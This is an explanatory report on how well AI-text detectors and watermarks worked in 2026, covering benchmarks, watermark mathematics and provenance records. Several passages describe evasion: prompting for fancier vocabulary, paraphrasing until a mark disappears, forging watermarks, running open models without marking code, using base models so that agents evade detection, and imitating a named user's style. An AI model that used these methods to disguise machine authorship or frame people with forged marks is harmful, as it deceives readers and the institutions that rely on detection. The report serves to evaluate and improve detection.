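Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models of the time (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with the same substance and structure but different wording. The researchers then ran three commercial detectors and, as a baseline, a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output, which is essentially a 2019 design.

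| Detector | False-positive rate, lowest to highest by genre | Miss rate, lowest to highest by genre and generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.75% | 0% to 2.0% |
| OriginalityAI | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% |

The bottom row shows how much worse a detector gets if nobody retrains it. That detector wrongly flagged 78% of the human news articles and missed half of the product reviews by GPT-4.1. The commercial detectors made few errors on the same texts, and their highest error rates were all on short reviews.

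These are best-case figures, because for each detector and genre Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximized the detection rate minus the false-positive rate on the same texts they were testing. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a teacher or an editor would have no way of knowing these values. The choice of threshold matters little for Pangram, because its errors on GPT-4.1 text stayed below 2% at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, but it may matter more for the other detectors.

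Detectors from the research literature did worse. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on subjects and generators new to them. The detectors performed poorly at a fixed false-positive rate, and moderate changes to the generator's instructions were enough to evade them. The claim that detectors keep pace therefore applies only to a few commercial products and, lately, to the strongest general models.

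The lowest reported error rates come from Pangram's own staff. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000 human documents, and a miss rate of 0.34%. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by about 24,000, compared with about 3 for OpenAI's 2023 classifier.

eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* reports that Pangram's developers measured false positives on a million English web texts and misses on 519,993 texts by 26 generators. The miss rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.6% for Grok 4.3. The previous version of Pangram had missed 2.0% overall. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake...* (2026) reports that the new classifier is six times as large as its predecessor.

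The technical report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which can't come from the same texts and scores as the two error rates. At those rates, the machine text is above the threshold and the human text is below it in 99.66% of random pairs, so the AUROC, the share of pairs in which the machine text scores higher, would have to be at least 0.9966. If the 0.9916 comes from another collection, the miss rate and the false-positive rate on that collection add up to at least 0.84% at any threshold. A sum of 0.84% would still be very good, but it is more than twice the sum of the two reported rates.

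Outside tests support the false-positive rate better than the miss rate. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before commercial chatbots, and it flagged two. The true rate for such pages could be from about 0.001% to 0.036%, a range that includes the company's figure. The open version of Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the pages, but Pangram 4 flagged none of those, so the open version's flags were probably errors rather than early machine text. Isley and colleagues also found very low false-positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero on admissions essays from before ChatGPT when they counted only the "AI" label. When they also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts, its rate rose about tenfold.

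Pangram's detectors miss more machine-written text outside the company's own tests. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English machine texts in Visokay and colleagues' multilingual benchmark, nearly twice as many as the open version did. Version 4.1 missed about 3% of the fully machine-written documents in Desai and colleagues' collection of English and non-English texts, roughly nine times the rate in Pangram's own report.

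### General models as detectors

In 2026 general language models caught up with these specialized products. Desai and colleagues cite a September evaluation by Vals AI, a model-testing company, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors. Vals AI used private writing samples, which are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The title, *Has the bitter lesson come for AI detectors?*, alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually tend to beat specialized ones.

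Desai and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, tested the idea on a larger scale in November. They pooled 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web text and academic writing. Each model received one document and a fixed prompt, with no examples for comparison and no web access. It had to estimate how much of the ideas and how much of the prose came from AI, and support its answer with quotations from the document. The researchers counted a share of at least half as a judgment that the text was AI.

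Ten models worked through the full corpus, which came to 36,427 documents after the researchers removed ambiguous labels and refusals:

- 16,149 that a model had written entirely
- 11,689 that a person had written entirely
- 8,539 in which a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas
- 50 stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas

On this corpus, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written documents. Of the 9,687 English human documents whose origin the researchers trusted, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none, a difference too small to show which is better.

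To see how the skill had developed, the researchers gave all 72 models a smaller sample of 860 documents. These are the shares of correct verdicts, averaged over the four kinds of document:

| Model | Released | Prose | Ideas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

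Coin flips would get both answers right a quarter of the time, so GPT-4o was practically guessing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was only slightly better than GPT-5.2 had been ten months earlier. The share of documents on which a model got both answers right correlated at r = 0.94 with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and covers 61 of the models. General capability therefore accounts for about 88% of the variation between those models, although none of them is a purpose-built detector.

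When the models judged prose, they did worst on documents that combined human ideas with AI prose. Fable 5.2 recognized the prose as AI in 81% of those documents, compared with 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones. Part of the gap comes from how the documents were labeled, since the category includes texts in which a model changed only a few words. When judging ideas, most of the strong models did worst on the 50 stories that people wrote from a model's ideas. Gemini 4 Argon recognized the ideas as AI in only 30% of those stories, though Fable 5.2 did so in 98%.

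Most of the 24 datasets are public, so the models might have seen some of the documents in training. Desai and colleagues ran several checks for this. On 200 stories that postdate the models' training data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main corpus. They also changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, to test whether the models were simply treating old texts as human. For the three strong models they tried, this changed at most four verdicts of each kind, no more than asking the same question twice did.

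A further check used 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released, and its results are harder to interpret. The frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human. Even the lowest rate is about fifty times Carbon's rate on the older documents. Either the models make more mistakes on current journalism, or they caught machine text that Pangram missed. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

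Several of the researchers have ties to the companies whose products they tested. Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, Jenna Russell co-wrote the Pangram 4 report, and Pangram donated credits. John Wieting works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The study's cost comparison is unfavorable to Pangram, though. GPT-6.1 Sol matched it on prose for $27 per thousand documents at list price, compared with $376 for Pangram.

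### Why better generators can mean better detectors

Detectors can improve along with generators because a modern detector is itself a language model, or a classifier built on one. The pessimistic predictions were mostly based on a generator that improves while the detector stays the same. To estimate the likelihood ratio, a detector needs a good picture of how people and models write, which a better language model can provide. The newest generators also supply up-to-date machine text to pair with human text when training detectors. The spread of machine text across the web may help too, because models trained on web data are exposed to a lot of it. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the filtered web text from August 2026 was AI-generated.

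The idea that detectors can keep pace with language models is older than ChatGPT. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that wrote convincing news articles, and then tested ways to detect them. Grover itself was the most accurate detector, at 92%, while the best detector built on another model reached 73%.

Detection could improve even if generators came closer to human writing, because only some of a detector's errors are unavoidable. The total variation distance between human and machine text sets a minimum error rate for every detector. The remaining errors come from the detector's imperfect estimate of the likelihood ratio, and a better language model can remove those. OpenAI's 2023 classifier had a 26% detection rate and a 9% false-positive rate, which shows only that the distance was at least 0.17 on the text it was tested on. The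 best detectors now show a distance of at least about 0.97 on fully machine-written text. The test texts differ, but the comparison suggests that most of the early detectors' errors came from poor estimates of the likelihood ratio.

**The same reasoning suggests that the trend may not continue.** Detectors have improved since 2023 by closing the gap between them and the best possible detector. For plain machine-written documents that gap is now nearly closed, so detectors have little room left to improve. If generators do approach human writing from here on, further progress in language modeling will not keep detectors accurate.

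The correlation of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it looks. All 72 models judged the same 860 documents, so the result shows that newer models are better at recognizing a fixed set of texts. To keep pace, a detector has to recognize text by generators as strong as itself. A separate experiment by Desai and colleagues, which asked models to name the lab behind a machine-written text, provides some evidence on this. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct lab for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it did just as well on texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out after it. Strong models of autumn 2026 therefore still wrote in ways that another model could recognize, at least when nobody asked them to disguise their writing.

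Greater capability also helps people who want to hide AI authorship. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written them. For 45% of the 166 users who were familiar to the model and whom it could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended user. It could almost never do this for unfamiliar users. It is easier for a model to fool itself than to fool a trained detector, but Epoch AI found in July 2026 that commercial detectors also sometimes miss text that imitates a particular author.

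### The case against a lasting lead

Other researchers judged commercial detectors much more harshly that same year. Layton, Medeiros, Butler and Traynor presented their audit, *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), they took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT's release and had language models write a counterpart to each. They then ran five popular commercial detectors on all the papers. False-positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and miss rates from 0.3% to 99.6%.

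Two of the five detectors did well, which fits Jabarian and Imas's results. The range is so wide because the other three did badly, some of them worse than the detector OpenAI withdrew in 2023. A university that picks a product without testing it could easily end up with a bad one. That risk is a good reason for audits, but it isn't evidence against the best detectors.

The auditors also found that the detectors became much less reliable when they told the language model to use more complex vocabulary. An author can do this without special software by adding one sentence to the prompt. Traynor concludes that nobody should use these tools to judge individual cases, since people's careers are at stake. The audit came out before Pangram 4, whose developers report better resistance to attacks. But the company measured this itself, and the users who most want to evade a detector will keep trying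 new instructions.

Researchers can estimate a minimum for how much of the scientific literature is machine-written, though Traynor also says that they have no tools to measure it. If a detector's false-positive rate on a kind of writing is close to zero, nearly every flag is correct, and the real share is at least the flagged share. Missed texts, including those written to evade detection, make this minimum less informative but not wrong. Researchers can't determine the exact share, because nobody knows how many authors ask for fancier words.

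Tewari argues more generally that detectors "inevitably lag behind" generators, because a trained detector's examples go out of date whenever a new model appears and retraining is expensive. Statistical detectors often need the generator's word probabilities, which companies seldom publish. A detector is also useful only if people have access to it, but anyone with access can revise a text until it passes.

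Tewari wrote this in December 2025, and the first point is now somewhat weaker. A general model needs no special set of examples, and Opus 5.5 recognized the style of labs whose latest models it had never seen. Detection still lags, though. When Pangram updated its detector in May 2026, it listed better detection of the latest Claude and GPT models among the improvements, so the previous version had been missing some of that text. Pangram also reported a threefold improvement on text from users who had told a model to evade detection. People were already using those models and instructions before the update.

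A student can try a text on current detectors before handing it in, but not on the ones developers release later. An institution that keeps the text can therefore test it again once detectors have caught up. Retesting is little use to a conference that has to accept or reject a paper within weeks. It is much more useful to a university that can revoke a degree, or to someone who wants to know in 2028 how much of the web of 2026 came from machines.

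## The case that only deliberate marks will last

Pangram and the strongest general models of 2026 can recognize machine text only while generators write differently from people. Deliberate marks don't depend on that difference. They include watermarks, which are embedded in the choice of words, and provenance metadata, a signed record that accompanies a file.

### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the simplest well-known design in 2023. In the version that favors half of all tokens, it works like this:

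1. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a favored half and a disfavored half. The split changes at every step.
2. It raises the model's raw scores for the favored tokens by a fixed amount, which multiplies the odds of a favored token by a fixed factor.
3. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.
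4. To test a text later, someone with the key recreates every split and counts the favored tokens.

A person who writes without the key lands on a favored token about half the time. In a text of n tokens, the expected count is therefore n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The test measures how far the actual count is above that:

z = (favored tokens − n/2) / (√n/2)

An unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 100 favored tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. With 120 favored tokens, z = 2.83, and about one unmarked text in 350 would score that high. With 140, z = 5.66, and the chance falls to about one in 130 million.

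For a given share of favored tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so four times as much text doubles it:

| Share of favored tokens | z at 50 tokens | z at 200 tokens | z at 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Watermark tests have a more predictable false-positive rate than other detectors. A trained detector's rate is an estimate that may not hold for new kinds of writing. A watermark key is random and unrelated to how anyone writes, so the threshold determines the rate. For one false flag in a million human texts, the threshold is a z-score of about 4.75, or 134 favored tokens out of 200. A student writing in a second language is no more likely to reach it than a novelist. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, so a careful detector counts a repeated phrase only once.

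A watermark is hard to detect in short texts, which have few tokens to count, and in highly constrained texts, where the model has few real choices. Suppose that step 2 multiplies the odds of a favored token by 1.5. If the two halves of the vocabulary are equally likely, 60% of the tokens come out favored, and a text of 400 tokens brings z to 4. But if the model is 99% sure of one token, the adjustment rarely changes the outcome. The favored share rises from 50% to at most 50.4%, and it would take more than 200,000 such tokens to reach the same z. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work and has reached "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so a watermark cannot affect the choice.

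### Watermarks that change only the randomness

Raising the scores of favored tokens changes the model's probabilities and slightly lowers the quality of the text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) distinguishes watermarks that do this from a second family, which leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the random numbers used to pick each token. This family goes back to a proposal the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in 2022 while at OpenAI.

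In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives a token probability p, the software computes r^(1/p) and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose the model gives "overcast" 75% and "grey" 25%:

- If their numbers are 0.8 and 0.6, the results are 0.74 and 0.13, and "overcast" wins.
- If their numbers are 0.3 and 0.9, the results are 0.20 and 0.66, and "grey" wins.

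Over all possible keys, "overcast" is chosen exactly 75% of the time, as it would be without a watermark. But a token is more likely to be chosen when its r is high, so the tokens in a marked text tend to have high r values. A detector can add up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens. The average is 1 per token in unmarked text and 1.5 where the model chose between two equally likely words. After 200 such choices, the total is about 300 instead of 200, which is seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Where only one word is possible, the average stays at 1.

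SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and uses the key to give each a pseudorandom value. Candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher value advances. A toy version has two candidates, one round and values of 0 or 1, with a coin flip to break ties. If two words are equally likely, half of the draws produce the same word twice, so the tournament has no effect. In the other half, the winner has a value of 1 three times in four. The average value is therefore 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the detector looks for this excess. Additional rounds strengthen the signal. SynthID-Text also has a setting that distorts the model's probabilities to make the mark stronger.

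A drawback of Aaronson's design is that the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer unless the software varies the seed. OpenAI's textGrain, from October 2026, limits how much the key can affect the choice of word. The Chinese news report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives an example from Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, in which a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, and both remain possible under any one key. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key removes 12% of the entropy. TextGrain sets a limit on this percentage, which is 100% in Aaronson's method.

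### Undetectable without the key

Christ, Gunn and Zamir took the idea further in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). They proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a model's output can carry a watermark that no efficient algorithm can detect without the key, even if it can send the model many prompts it chooses.

In the scheme, the model writes the opening of each response using ordinary random numbers. Once the opening contains enough entropy that it will practically never recur, the software combines it with the key to produce the random numbers for the rest. These numbers look ordinary to anyone without the key, so the text looks unmarked. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words match them. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal the mark, because each response has a different opening.

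This answers the argument that detection must fail as models improve. The AUROC bound limits detectors by the total variation distance between human and machine text. If a model imitated people perfectly, that distance would be zero, and nobody without the key could do better than guess. But the text the model writes under one particular key has its own distribution, which can be almost entirely separate from human writing, so the key holder could still identify it easily. In the example of 200 two-way choices, a person would almost never match the key as well as the model does.

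The strength of a watermark depends on how many plausible next words a model can choose from, not on how much its writing differs from a person's. People can express most things in many ways, so a model that imitated them perfectly would still have many words to choose from. Better imitation removes the accidental traces that ordinary detectors rely on, but leaves the watermark. The watermark would weaken if models put more of their probability on a single next word.

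### How well watermarks work now

Nobody outside the companies can measure the watermarks in commercial products, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the setting that leaves probabilities unchanged. OpenAI has published its own results for textGrain, which Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports. All the detection rates below are at a false-positive rate of 1%:

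| Watermark | Kind of text | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, open version | Answers to open-ended questions | 39% | 56% to 59% |
| textGrain | Psychology content | about 80% | about 95% |

The open version might do better with a different detector, because Nemecek and colleagues scored texts by a simple average rather than with the trained detector that Google also supplies. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 paper from the French company Mistral, describes a variant of Aaronson's scheme that uses several secret keys to keep answers varied. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

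These rates matter because the EU's code of practice on marking sets a threshold of 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that the drafters chose this length after discussions with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). At 200 tokens, its own detector would miss a watermark like the open version of SynthID-Text more than half the time.

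Watermarks are even harder to detect in code. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other, barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. OpenAI likewise found substantially lower detection rates on mathematics than on psychology.

The open version had little effect on quality. On prose, turning on the watermark changed the output no more than changing the random seed did. On 364 programming problems, the share of correct programs was almost the same for Gemma and 3.1 percentage points lower for Llama.

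The best detectors that don't use a key, such as Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, do better than this on ordinary machine text. The test texts differ too much for a strict comparison, but watermarking clearly isn't the best available detection method in late 2026. The case for watermarking is that it would keep working if generators stopped leaving accidental traces.

### Removal, forgery and open models

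A watermark that survives imitation may not survive rewriting. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theorem that an attacker who can judge the quality of a text and generate rewrites can remove any watermark that preserves quality. The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the text is still as good, and repeats. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the equally good versions. Almost none of those can count as marked, because otherwise the test would also flag a lot of human writing. The theorem doesn't guarantee that removal is quick, and a watermark remains detectable after light editing if enough marked tokens are left.

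Some watermark designs tolerate less editing than others. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) models editing as replacing some tokens with words unrelated to the key. It proves that, under some combinations of editing and predictable text, Aaronson's watermark remains detectable while no test can detect textGrain's basic version.

Their theorem concerns the limit of very long texts, but it can give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the most likely next token typically has an 84% chance. Ignoring constant factors, Aaronson's mark could be detected if about 2.5% of the tokens still carry it, while textGrain's would need about 6.3%. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that the randomness textGrain preserves doesn't fully explain this difference. They construct another scheme that preserves as much randomness and is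 still detectable where textGrain is not.

Attackers can also forge a mark. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) describes how watermarks can be "stolen and copied". An attacker who sends a marked model many prompts and studies which words it uses unusually often may learn enough of the pattern to put it into other text. A forged mark could make a person's own work look machine-made, or make a company's model appear to have written something harmful. Cryptographers have designed schemes that let anyone test for a mark without being able to forge one, but the big providers keep their keys secret.

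Open-weight models are a more basic problem. The software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, and anyone who downloads a model can run it with software that doesn't. A law can require a company to mark its service's output, but it can't easily make a private user keep the marking code. People will therefore be able to get unmarked text for as long as good open models exist.

Before the EU made marking compulsory, competition discouraged companies from doing it. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, quotes a report on a 2023 OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison, a software developer, concluded that watermarking was bad for business and also ineffective, since a determined cheat could switch to another model.

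### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, after both had signed the EU code.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that all new Claude models would watermark their text. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and users can't turn it off. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. As of early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 covered models, ranging from Opus 3 to the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The watermark also appears when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings.

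According to Nemecek and colleagues, some users canceled their subscriptions in protest, and a tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than ten thousand stars on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Anthropic says the watermark carries no identifying information. Outsiders can't confirm this, because the output would look the same if a company gave each customer a different key, and the company could then trace a text by checking which key fits.

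OpenAI took a narrower approach. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which OpenAI published on October 5, 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that OpenAI planned to add the textGrain watermark over the following weeks to eligible output from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Customers who use its models through the developer API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI didn't say which models support it or what makes output eligible.

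Neither company lets the general public test a text. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, and for selected businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organizations and decides case by case. A university might get access to either, but an individual teacher or an accused student probably won't. OpenAI says it restricts access because the detector could miss watermarks or give false positives. Open access would also let people revise a text until the mark was gone. Aaronson said he was "gratified" that the EU had passed its law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...*).

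Each company uses its own key, so checking whether any machine wrote a text means testing it against every provider's key. False positives add up across these tests. If 20 providers each ran a test with a 1% false-positive rate, about 18% of human texts would fail at least one. A stricter threshold solves this, but it makes each test miss more machine-written text.

### What a mark proves

A watermark shows at most that a certain model chose many of the words. Anthropic says its test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

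How much editing it takes is a matter of dispute. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, warns that the mark will flag text that Claude only proofread, although the EU law exempts standard editing. Anthropic replies that a light proofread may leave too few words of Claude's to register. The simple half-and-half scheme shows why both can be right. Take a human essay of 1,000 tokens, and suppose that 70% of the tokens the model chooses are favored:

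| Tokens the model chose | Expected favored tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (corrected spelling and grammar) | 508 | 0.5 |
| 300 (improved the English throughout) | 560 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 (translated or wrote it) | 700 | 12.6 |

The first essay would pass any sensible test. The second would be flagged at a 1% false-positive rate, even though the student wrote most of the words and had all the ideas. Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, objects to watermarks in universities because they can't distinguish outsourced work from a student's own essay with English improved by AI. A university that allows help with language but forbids machine-written essays therefore can't enforce its rule with a watermark test alone.

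Failing to find a mark proves even less. The text may come from a model without a watermark, or from a watermarked model with unusual settings. The text may also be too short for the test, or someone may have paraphrased it. Suppose machines wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, half of those came from models with a watermark, and the test catches 80% of the watermarked essays at a 1% false-positive rate. It finds 400 machine essays and misses 600. Machines wrote 6.3% of the 9,510 essays without a detected mark, compared with 10% of all the essays.

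### Signed records and how they get lost

Provenance metadata is a short, signed record of how a file was made. Under the C2PA standard, the software that creates a file writes this record and computes a digital fingerprint of the content, a number that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs both with the software company's private key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since.

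A signed record has two advantages over a watermark. It can describe in detail what happened to a file, and anyone can check it without a secret key. Anthropic attaches such records to images and other supported files and has a free public checker for them. OpenAI has one too, though its result is inconclusive when it finds nothing.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that people can strip out the provenance record, and that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can destroy it by accident. OpenAI therefore also adds an invisible watermark to its images, which can survive a screenshot but holds less information. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the record and the watermark can contradict each other if someone edits a file that has both.

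Ordinary copying and pasting separates text from any record attached to its file. A student who pastes an answer from a chat window into an essay, for example, transfers only the words.

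## Whether language models are moving toward human writing

Watermarks matter most if the accidental differences between machine and human writing disappear. The argument that detection must fail depends on those differences disappearing as better models imitate people more closely. But the models people use are pretrained on human text, which moves their style toward human writing, and then post-trained to write in the polished manner of an assistant, which moves it away again.

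Pretraining rewards a base model for matching people's habits. If people open 30% of essays with a question, the model scores best by doing so about as often.

Post-training aims instead to make the kind of answer that raters prefer more likely, and little in it rewards variety. Developers usually show the model examples of good answers, then have raters, who may be people or other models, choose between pairs of its answers. Suppose that raters choose a polished wording over a plain one in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical model of this process, training multiplies the odds of the polished wording by 1.5^(1/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor is about 58. A model that started out using both wordings equally often would end up using the polished one 98% of the time. Training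 therefore turns a mild preference among raters into a fixed habit that a detector can easily learn.

### What post-training changes

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of post-training using the openings of 500 human texts, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. Nearly all date from before ChatGPT. For each opening, a base model and the assistant built from it each wrote a continuation about as long as the human original. The detector comparison covered eight open assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

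Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag the assistants more often, and it also wrongly flagged a lot of human text in this test.

Some of the gap comes from differences in the prompts. The base models continued the opening, while the assistants were asked to write, for example, a news article that began with it. When three of the assistants received only the opening, their detection rates were still 31, 51 and 90 percentage points higher than those of the matching base models. Post-training therefore makes text easier to detect even with identical prompts, though the size of the effect varies widely between models.

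Anand and colleagues also checked how much of each continuation appears word for word in a collection of about 600 billion tokens, nearly all from before 2023. The table gives the share of words that fall in matching passages of at least ten words:

| Kind of writing | Human | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 64.7% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Short stories | 67.6% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
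| News articles | 55.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| College essays | 51.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| Opinion pieces | 18.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |

The human figures are inflated because the collection draws on some of the same sources as the human texts. Base models may also have reproduced passages from their training data. The difference between base models and assistants is more informative. After post-training, models reuse fewer existing human phrases in all five kinds of writing.

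### Why a detector can miss base-model text

Pangram's low detection rate on base models doesn't show that their text is close to human text, because another detector, DivEye, did far better on it. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) describes DivEye, which is based on the idea that people mix routine phrases with sudden odd choices, while machine text is more even. DivEye runs a text through a small language model, records how surprising each token is, and summarizes the sequence in nine numbers, including the average surprise, its variance and how abruptly it changes from one token to the next. A simple classifier learns to separate human from machine text using only those numbers.

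Basani and Chen trained a single DivEye classifier on human text and on the output of eight versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. On new texts, the classifier was 97.33% accurate for the base model and 100% accurate for the versions trained to reason at length and those trained with DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

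This ranking agrees with Anand and colleagues' results, but the difference is tiny. Two errors in 75 texts, or four in 150, would give an accuracy of 97.33%, so only a few texts separate the base model from a perfect score. The high accuracy for the base model is the more important result. If the classifier did equally well on human text, the total variation distance between the base model's output and the human texts was at least about 0.95.

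The two detectors differ mainly in their training data. The machine texts in Pangram's training set are counterparts to human texts, written on request, which is a job for assistant models. A classifier trained on them learns to recognize the assistant style, which base models lack. DivEye's training data included base-model text, so its classifier could learn whatever other traces that text contains.

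That detector may have had an easier task than it would with the best base models. OLMo-3-7B is fairly small, and Basani and Chen used a range of sampling settings, some of which may make text more repetitive. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged larger base models less often than smaller ones. For the two largest, it flagged only 3 of 30 continuations by the 27-billion-parameter model and 1 of 30 by the 32-billion-parameter model. This could be because base models approach human writing as they grow, or because the larger ones have fewer of the assistant habits that Pangram looks for. Only a detector trained on the larger models' output could distinguish between these explanations.

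### The style that assistants share

AI assistants share much of their style, so a detector doesn't have to learn each one separately. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of British English texts from many genres and compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. They scored style on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. Each dimension groups grammatical features that tend to occur together, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, which both indicate narrative.

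Most of the models made the text denser with information and less personally involved, and spelled out references that people had left to context. Varying how randomly the models chose words made no systematic difference. Models from the same company were usually no more similar to each other than to competitors' models.

The base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters, matched human style most closely. Its continuations differed from the originals about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The much older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the references that most assistants spelled out. Newer and larger models weren't necessarily closer to human style, so these results show no general movement toward it. However, the newest models in the study date from 2025. A model that matches people on six averages can also still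 differ from them in other detectable ways.

English is also the most favorable case. In Czech, the best model in the benchmark was about as far from human style as the worst models were in English. This suggests that if models do converge on human style, they will do so later in languages with less training data.

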